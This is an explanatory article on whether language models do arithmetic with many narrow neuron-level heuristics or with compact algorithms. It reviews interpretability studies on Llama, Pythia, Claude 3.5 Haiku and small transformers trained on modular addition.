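# Do Language Models Compute With Many Heuristics or With Compact Algorithms?

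## What does it mean for a model to compute with heuristics instead of an algorithm?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "226 − 68 =", a good one continues with 158, although nobody programmed it to subtract. It developed a method during training, which adjusted billions of numbers in the network to improve its predictions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out such methods by studying the network's internals. Some of their findings describe a compact algorithm, a procedure that takes much less space to describe than the list of cases it handles. Others describe heuristics, which are narrow rules that each respond to one pattern in the input and favor some answers, but aren't right on every input. When the answer depends on the sum of many heuristics' small effects, researchers call them a bag of heuristics.

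Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied that phrase to arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They asked whether language models add column by column, as children do, or recall sums from their training text, and concluded that neither description fits.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or whole numbers. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a single token for each number up to 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long. Each token becomes a vector of a few thousand numbers, and one such vector per position travels through all the layers. The layers add to this vector and never overwrite it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer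 i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the running vector (the "residual stream"), a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's vector. In the subtraction example, the model has to produce its answer at the "=" sign, where the vector initially holds nothing about 226 or 68, so attention heads must copy information about both numbers and the minus sign to that position.

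The MLP consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as two sets of weights. The input weights detect a pattern, and the output weights form a vector that the neuron adds to the running vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern matched. A neuron is therefore well suited to implementing a rule of the form "if this pattern, then more of that answer".

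After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and another function turns the logits into probabilities. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of "158" is also a sum (apart from a rescaling step), with a contribution from every attention head and every neuron. A bag of heuristics fits this architecture easily, but the additive form is not evidence that a model uses one, because a network that ran an exact procedure in its early layers would also compute its logits as sums.

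### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the model's vectors. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates. In Llama3-8B, the probes succeeded only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that probe results show correlation, not cause.

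Researchers use activation patching to test whether a part of the model affects its answer. They copy that part's activity from one run into another. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and stored the activity of every attention head and MLP layer. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of a single head or layer with its stored activity. If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the answer depends on something that this head or layer carries.

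Ablation switches off part of a model by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. Suppose a neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Ablating it should make the model worse at "226 − 68 =" but have little effect on "226 − 26 =". A known weakness of the method is that the replacement value may never occur in normal operation. Rai and colleagues give the example of activity that lies on a circle, whose average is the centre, which no real input produces.

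Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. One remedy is to train a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long dictionary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the problem 36 + 59, one feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and fed another that stood for sums ending in 5. A separate path led to a feature for sums near 92, and the two paths together gave 95. The dictionary reproduces the model imperfectly. It also may not always be necessary, since Arora and colleagues found that plain MLP neurons gave explanations as sparse as dictionary features did, at least for subject-verb agreement.

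A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that carries out one task. Researchers usually find it by ranking parts by their causal effect and keeping the top of the list. For the agreement task (after "The parents", prefer "are" to "is"), Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly. The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit and computes the circuit's faithfulness:

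F = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

The score is often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If the full model scores 10, the fully ablated model scores 2 and the circuit scores 9, then F = 7/8, or about 0.88. F is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model and 1 when it scores the same as the full model.

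F has no upper limit, so it is not a percentage explained, though many papers read it that way. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, because ablating the rest of the model raised the score far above its normal level. In *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help performance and for finding every part that affects it, including harmful ones. Anyone who wants the full algorithm needs the harmful parts too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in procedure often shift the score significantly. Even an F of 0.95 shows only that the circuit contains the right parts, not whether those parts compute with heuristics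 or an algorithm.

### Three ways to answer 226 − 68

A network could subtract by storing a table of answers, with 158 in the cell for 226 and 68. If both numbers are between 0 and 300 and no result is negative, the table has 45,451 cells. Extending it to 999 takes 500,500. Such a network would do well on problems that were common in its training text and badly on rare ones, however easy they look to a person. It would have no stored answer for a pair that never appeared in training.

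The schoolbook procedure is far smaller. In the units column, 6 is less than 8, so we borrow: 16 − 8 = 8. The tens column now holds 1, so we borrow again: 11 − 6 = 5. The hundreds column has 1 left, and the answer is 158. The procedure requires only a table of single-digit subtractions, with and without a borrow, and an instruction to repeat for each column. It works for numbers of any length, as long as the machine has room for the columns. Its errors are regular. A network that did not reduce the tens after the first borrow would answer 168, and its answer would be ten too high on every problem of that kind.

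Suppose a model subtracts using three partial rules, each of which adds a point to some of the possible answers. The first responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and adds a point to every answer in that range. The second responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, and adds a point to every answer ending in 8. The third responds when the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, in that order, on division by 3, and adds a point to every answer with remainder 2. Only 158 gets all three points, so the rules together pick out the right answer even though none of them performs subtraction.

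Such a bag of heuristics is smaller than the table but larger than the procedure. The range rule alone applies to 4,216 of the 45,451 problems, so there are far fewer rules than cells, but covering all the results takes many ranges, endings and remainders. Errors occur where a rule fails to respond to an input it should cover, or where the rules favor the right answer only weakly. If the remainder rule failed to respond to 226 − 68, then 158, 168 and 178 would tie, and the likely mistake would be a number of about the right size with the right last digit. The model can still solve a pair that never occurred in training if the rules cover its region. On 4,226 − 68, the last-digit rule could still help, but every range rule built for three-digit results would be useless.

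The transformer design doesn't rule out the procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer on six-digit addition, worked out the algorithms it had learned, and then inserted its parts into a larger model that also learned subtraction. But these models were trained only on arithmetic, whereas a general-purpose model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Its tokens also may not suit the schoolbook method, which needs separate digits. Llama3-8B, for example, receives 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with one token per digit might work differently.

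### Two working definitions of a heuristic

For Nikankin and colleagues, a neuron implements a heuristic when it activates for a numerical pattern and promotes answers that match. They inspected neurons to compile a list of patterns, which includes ranges, remainders, digit templates (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place), equal operands and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. To test a neuron against a pattern that fits k problems, they score the neuron on each problem and take the k problems with the highest scores. If at least 60% of these fit the pattern, the neuron counts as an instance of the heuristic. For neurons that promote answers directly, the score is the activation multiplied by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer. For neurons that respond to only one operand, which often prepare information for later layers, the score is the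 activation alone.

The 60% threshold is loose, since a neuron can pass even if 40% of its strongest cases don't fit the pattern. The list of patterns is also biased towards those that people can recognise, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines a heuristic in terms of the task rather than the network. The models have to choose the larger of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A rule based on a simple cue is a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. "Choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm. "Choose the larger unit" correctly picks 1.2 m, but it is also a heuristic because it gives the wrong answer for 300 cm and 2 m. A bag of heuristics is a weighted sum of such cues.

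Under this definition, a model that works with cues should err where they conflict and nearly cancel. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers 110 and 1.2 differ by +1.96 and the units by −2, which leaves a margin of −0.04. Sasaki and colleagues found that errors gather around such near-ties. There, the direction of the two cues alone (which number and which unit is larger) accounted for 76% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on metric lengths, while the true margin accounted for 2%. They add that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that a good fit does not identify the mechanism.

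Definitions of a heuristic do not always agree. A cue in the sense of Sasaki and colleagues need not correspond to any one neuron. Their criterion is also easy to meet: even the ones column of schoolbook subtraction qualifies, because it gets most problems wrong when used alone. Two heuristics can even add up to an exact method. Adding the full log difference of the numbers to the full log difference of their units of measurement, with equal weights, gives a total with the correct sign for every pair. The evidence for a bag of heuristics in their experiment is therefore that coarse cues predicted the model's near-tie preferences much better than the exact differences did in the same kind of linear fit. Finding heuristics in a network does not settle whether it computes with an algorithm until someone shows how they combine, and researchers dispute whether the distinction is sharp enough to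 support strong conclusions.

### Why the length of an explanation matters

Rai and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison assumes that readable source code exists. A network's weights already describe its behaviour completely and exactly, but nobody can understand a description eight billion numbers long. Full reverse engineering is feasible only if an explanation can be much shorter than the weights.

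One paragraph can explain how a model subtracts by the schoolbook method, and a reader can use it to predict the model's answers for numbers nobody has tried. If the model uses a bag of heuristics instead, the explanation has to list the rules, the cases they miss and how strongly each one favors particular answers. Predicting a new answer then means adding up the rules' effects. Llama3-8B has roughly 450,000 neurons, so if most of them needed their own line, the explanation would run to hundreds of thousands of lines before covering the attention heads.

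Asking the model how it computes does not solve the problem. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had found inside the model. Their tools gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call even those accounts simplifications. Narrower goals may still be achievable if full reverse engineering fails. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and they could change which state capital Llama named by steering those neurons, even though most of the network remained unexplained.

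## What happens inside a language model when it answers an arithmetic problem?

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and no worked examples. They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so a model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. Only the two Llama models are good at these problems.

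| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores overstate the older models' ability to divide, because only the whole-number part of each quotient counts, which makes the answer to about half of the division problems 0.

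### From the numbers to the "=" sign

To find the parts that matter, Nikankin and colleagues patched every attention head and MLP layer in turn. They measured how far each swap moved the model from its original answer r towards r′, the answer to the problem that supplied the new activity:

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is a probability before the swap and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose a swap from "21 + 17 =" cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The fractions are then (0.9 − 0.3)/0.3 and (0.003 − 0.001)/0.001. Both equal 2, so E = 2. Because the changes are relative, a threefold change counts the same for a likely answer as for a very unlikely one.

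In Llama3-8B, neurons in the first MLP layer attach numerical information to each number separately. One activates for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads then copy information to the "=" position. A head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. When the researchers blocked all earlier attention into the positions these heads read from, the circuit worked as well as before. So the model doesn't need to combine information about the two numbers before the "=" position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards have to combine it.

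Addition, subtraction and division need six attention heads each, and multiplication needs 20. With the other heads fixed at their average activity, faithfulness averages 0.96 across the four operators and is lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. Faithfulness is a rescaled version of the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it doesn't measure the share of problems the circuit solves. If the right answer had a logit of 24 and a wrong one had 25, the score before rescaling would be 0.96, but the model would answer wrongly.

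### What single neurons respond to

Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit further. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's total, are enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons per operator. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to one operator, but this figure may overstate how separate the operators' neurons are. Their appendix gives the average overlap between two operators' sets as 54%, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 3,200 with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set.

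Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on every pair of operands and listed the numbers that its output promotes most. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. For one addition neuron in the last layer, the ten most promoted numbers are 250 to 259. For a multiplication neuron in layer 30, all ten are multiples of 13. Other neurons respond to a single operand. One subtraction neuron in layer 16 activates when the second number ends in 8, but the numbers it promotes (such as 369, 271 and 761) have no visible connection with that. The researchers call such a neuron an indirect heuristic because its output seems to supply information to later layers.

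Their labelling procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one of their heuristic types, but a match is stronger evidence for some types than for others. A neuron has to agree with a rule on only 60% of its strongest cases to count as a match. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with no connection to parity would still agree with an "even first number" rule about half the time. Chance agreement with "result divisible by 13" is around 8%, so a 60% match with that rule is much stronger evidence. The procedure also tries many rules on each neuron, including 83 possible remainder rules for each operand and another 83 for the result.

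Labels can also be broader than the behaviour of the neurons they describe. One subtraction neuron is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16. The researchers could not identify the activation patterns of the unlabelled 9%, but these neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

In the earlier example, the range cue (150 to 180) leaves 31 candidates, and the last-digit cue narrows them to 158, 168 and 178. A narrower range cue (150 to 160) can then replace the remainder cue and leave only 158.

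To see how the cues' small additions turn into probabilities, suppose that the 1,000 tokens for the numbers 0 to 999 start with equal logits, and that each cue adds 2 to the logit of every answer it fits.

| Answers | How many | Cues that fit | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | both ranges and last digit | 6 |
| The rest of 150–160 | 10 | both ranges | 4 |
| 168 and 178 | 2 | wide range and last digit | 4 |
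| The rest of 150–180 | 18 | wide range | 2 |
| Other numbers ending in 8 | 97 | last digit | 2 |
| Everything else | 872 | none | 0 |

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. For 158, that is e⁶, or about 403, out of a total of about 2,780, which gives a probability of 14.5%. This makes 158 the most probable answer, since the twelve next most probable answers have about 2% each. Suppose that two neurons supply each cue instead of one. All the added logits double, and the probability of 158 rises to 79%, although none of the cues is more precise. Many weak and redundant neurons can therefore produce a confident answer.

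### Switching heuristics off

If heuristics produce the answers, removing one should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues took each heuristic in turn, set all its neurons to zero, and tested 100 problems that fit its pattern and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. They say the drop was not larger partly because some neurons fail to activate on problems that fit their pattern, so removing them has no effect there. Each problem also fits several heuristics, so the remaining ones still promote the right answer.

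In the second experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that fit each problem's operands or correct result, then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much more than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. All four models showed the effect, and it was clearer in Llama3-70B than in the two older models.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that their labels predict where they matter, but it is weaker evidence against an algorithm. The experiment uses the right answer to select neurons, and for neurons that promote answers directly, the matching score already includes how strongly they promote that answer. Removing these neurons would do the same damage if an exact procedure computed 158 and they only passed the result to the output. The probes could not recover the answer anywhere before layer 16,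 so it is unlikely that an earlier procedure had already computed it. But an algorithm could still compute it between layer 16 and the output.

### Wrong answers and the course of training

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics could get a problem wrong because too few heuristics apply to it, or because those that apply contribute too little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics was not the cause. But the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was smaller on the failed problems. The difference and the sample were both small, so weak contributions may be only part of the explanation.

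Nikankin and colleagues used public training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined a snapshot every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, when the model first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. In the earlier snapshots, the heuristics that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the total effect of all heuristics present at the time. Removing 25 well-matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so a second method working in parallel is unlikely.

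On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because adjusting a trained model's activations would not give it an algorithm. But even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so its development may not resemble that of the Llama models, which solve nearly all of them. The researchers also chose the heuristic types by eye, used single-token numbers, and located the circuits using only problems the models solved correctly.

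### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examined dictionary features instead of neurons. It found a similar division of labour and showed more of the order in which the parts act. The researchers plotted each feature's activity on 10,000 addition prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and then traced which features influenced which others when the model added 36 and 59.

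When the model adds 36 and 59, the rough path to sums near 92 starts with a feature for adding something near 57, which feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The last-digit path starts with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, which feed a lookup feature for that combination, whose sum ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the two paths together can single out 95 if the rough path is accurate to within about four.

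In schoolbook addition, you carry the ten from 6 + 9 to the next column. In this account, the model doesn't need a separate carrying step, because the rough path estimates the sum of the full numbers and its estimate already includes that ten.

The lookup feature responds only to additions of numbers ending in 6 and 9, but it works in many kinds of text, including astronomical tables, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end, and academic citations. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Such a feature is equivalent to one entry in the single-digit addition table that children memorise and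 use in schoolbook addition. Claude's method differs from the schoolbook one in how it produces the rest of the number.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order in these computations than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. They asked whether models handle each digit position separately, even when a whole number is one token. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 have the same units task, 7 + 1, but differ in the other columns. If a neuron responds similarly to all problems with the same units task and differently to others, it probably helps produce the units digit. The researchers scored every neuron this way for each position, which gave them a circuit each for the units, tens and hundreds.

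Then they swapped the activity of one circuit between problems. The answer to 347 + 231 is 578, and the answer to 261 + 512 is 773. If only the units circuit's activity is moved from the second problem into the first, the model should answer 573, and in their example it did. They repeated this on 200 pairs of problems, none of which involved a carry. The table gives the share of additions on which the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted number.

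| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

In every case the intended hybrid gained more probability than any other mixture of the two answers' digits, which is strong evidence that the digit positions are partly separate. The separation is incomplete, however, because when the researchers swapped the units circuit in Llama3-8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the intended hybrid gained only 31. Other mixtures of the digits gained 18, and the remaining 30 or so went to answers that match neither problem. The circuits are also far from sparse, since they include about 60% of the neurons in each layer.

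Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics may be fragments of these digit circuits. For example, they found a neuron in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999, which are the results with a hundreds digit of 9. They also found one in the units circuit that responds to even results, since the last digit alone determines whether a number is even. They looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit in each of ten layers and describe the analysis as small and preliminary.

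The idea that each neuron handles one digit position fits some heuristics better than others. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10, but its remainder on division by 3, 7 or 13 depends on every digit. Neurons that track the second kind of remainder therefore cannot belong neatly to one position. The multiples-of-13 neuron comes from multiplication, which Baeumel and colleagues did not study.

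Any heuristic about the result also needs an input that already reflects both numbers. Checking whether a difference falls in a certain range is easy, because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and a difference is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Checking whether the result ends in 8 is harder, because it requires inputs whose values repeat every ten numbers. One proposal is that models get these inputs by representing numbers on a helix.

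### The missing carry

Carrying links the columns in schoolbook addition, so it's a natural place to look for an algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units circuit passes on the carry. They took 347 + 231 = 578 and inserted the units circuit's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if the circuit passes on the carry as well as the digit, or 572 if it supplies only the digit. The probability shifted mainly to 572, so the units circuit doesn't seem to pass on the carry.

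The model does contain information about carries. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan trained linear probes on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version of the model further trained to follow instructions. Yan found sums for individual digits and signals for carries in the middle layers, and the whole result in deeper layers. That order looks like a step-by-step procedure, though probes alone cannot establish that the model follows one.

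*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a direct attempt to control the carry. The researchers used matched pairs of problems in which a chosen column receives a carry in only one problem, and reversing the carry should change only that column's digit. Probes again detected carry information, but neither steering along the probes' directions nor swapping activity between paired problems reliably produced the expected change. One kind of swap failed on all 64 test pairs. The models may not use a carry in the schoolbook sense, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place. They say their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

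A transformer can learn to carry when its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication problems whose answers had a space before each digit. The model learned to encode the incoming carry at that space, just before it had to write the digit. According to the paper, large language models differ because their training text never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

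### Symbols, words and code

The four-token format leaves it unclear whether the heuristic neurons do arithmetic in general or only respond to bare equations. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in Llama3-8B and two smaller Llama models. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama3-8B got 75% right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

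The researchers ranked neurons by causal effect in each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest at around 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, as long as enough were included. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance steeply, while removing the same number of random neurons had very little effect.

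Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved when they were written as code or words but not as symbols. They copied the activity of the neurons shared across formats from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for each format, and that it fails when this circuit is in the wrong state.

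The repair rate shows that the neurons represent answers in a form that works across formats, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model arrives at them. The successful run had the same operands, so its later layers already held the right answer, and copying their activity may simply copy that answer. The method also isn't a practical way to fix arithmetic, because it requires a run that has already succeeded.

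The labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, although this was far above chance and partial agreement was common. The share was highest for addition, at 54%, and only 24% for subtraction. Some of the disagreement may be noise from the 60% threshold, where a small change in activation can add or remove a label. A neuron's role may also depend on its context more than a single label suggests.

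### Longer numbers, different parts

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) changed the size of the numbers instead of the format. They divided addition into 64 tasks by how many digits each number had, from one to eight, and gave them to Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. They measured which attention heads mattered for each task. They expected a model with a general method to use the same heads for every task.

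The model used one group of heads for numbers of equal length, another for problems with a one-digit number, and heads spread more widely across the model for the remaining problems. For problems with a one-digit number, the heads also differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second. Sun and colleagues call these changes algorithmic phase transitions.

However, the model could use different heads to run the same algorithm. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the digits of longer numbers are in different positions, and the model may need other heads to retrieve them. The study also compared only attention heads, on the assumption that attention carries out the algorithm and MLPs mostly retrieve facts, but in the Llama models the MLPs do most of the combining.

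A follow-up paper, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), addressed part of this objection. It measured the importance of over 79,000 connections in the same model, including those to and from the MLP layers, and compared the rankings for each pair of tasks. When the correlation required to group tasks was 0.6, the 64 tasks formed about five families. At 0.4 they formed a single family, and as the threshold approached 1, nearly every task became its own family. The number of "algorithms" therefore depends on the chosen threshold. The tasks share a core of components, and each also relies on components that matter less for other tasks.

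The behavioural evidence does not depend on such a threshold. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, and the model usually did better with the longer number first. Accuracy also dropped steeply between similar tasks, such as from six-digit plus six-digit sums to six-digit plus seven-digit sums. A general addition procedure could lose some accuracy as numbers grow, but the order of the numbers should matter little. Naganna and colleagues kept every number below 1,000, so their evidence for shared neurons covers changes in wording but not in length.

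## Are the arithmetic heuristics parts of one trigonometric method?

A last-digit rule needs an input that repeats every ten numbers, and a position on a circle can provide one. Researchers first found calculation with circles in models far smaller than Llama that were trained only on modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. With p = 12, 8 + 6 = 2, as on a clock face.

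### The Clock method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo p. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. With p = 12 and k = 1, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is the position of 2.

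The network holds coordinates instead of angles, and it can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying those of the inputs:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 8 and 6, the first line gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is cos 60°. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a single circle with p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-best answer scores 0.994. The network therefore uses several values of k. Each value arranges the numbers in a different order, so two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another.

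Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by removing particular waves from the network's activity. They also found that during training the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circular method, and finally dropped the memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues found no comparable switch in Pythia-6.9B, whose heuristics kept developing until the end of training.

### The Pizza method and the integral inside it

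The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can supply. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with fixed, uniform attention and found that they use a different method. These networks average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

Here Eₐ and E_b are the positions of a and b, and their midpoint lies on a line at half the angle of the sum. The MLP doubles that angle, and candidate c gets the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). This method requires an absolute value instead of a product, which suits neurons with the common ReLU function because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

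Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza method, since each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. It fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. When the researchers reduced one of these networks to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. That circle alone solved only 33% of the problems, but three circles together solved 91%. This compact method gets its accuracy by combining several copies that fail on different problems, which resembles a bag of heuristics except that every copy follows the same formula.

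Zhong and colleagues checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running every input, without explaining how its neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, supplied the explanation. Nearly every one of the 512 neurons in their main network works mostly with one circle and has its own offset angle φ. The angle in its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from a weight, and from the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron adds this to the score of candidate c:

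ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

We can check this by substituting θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The sine terms integrate to zero by symmetry, which leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2. That integral is ⅔.

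Each neuron thus acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. Someone who examined one neuron alone could reasonably call it a heuristic, because it fires for certain sums and promotes certain answers, but the formula accounts for the whole group.

The actual sums differ from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the error from the weights, without running every input, but this limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron wrote to the same circle it read from. The error was below 10% for 82% of the circles in those 100 networks.

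Their main network also does not follow the Pizza method as purely as its design suggests. The Clock formula fits the network's final scores better than the Pizza formula does (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). The neurons have a weaker wave component at twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score in the very cases where the Pizza method is weak.

### One scheme behind the variants

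McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

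The networks do something similar with approximate remainders, even when p is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. They prove that a first-layer neuron whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b fires only on such a set, and that the set contains the right answer. Neurons with different circles pick out different sets, and the right answer is the number these sets share. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

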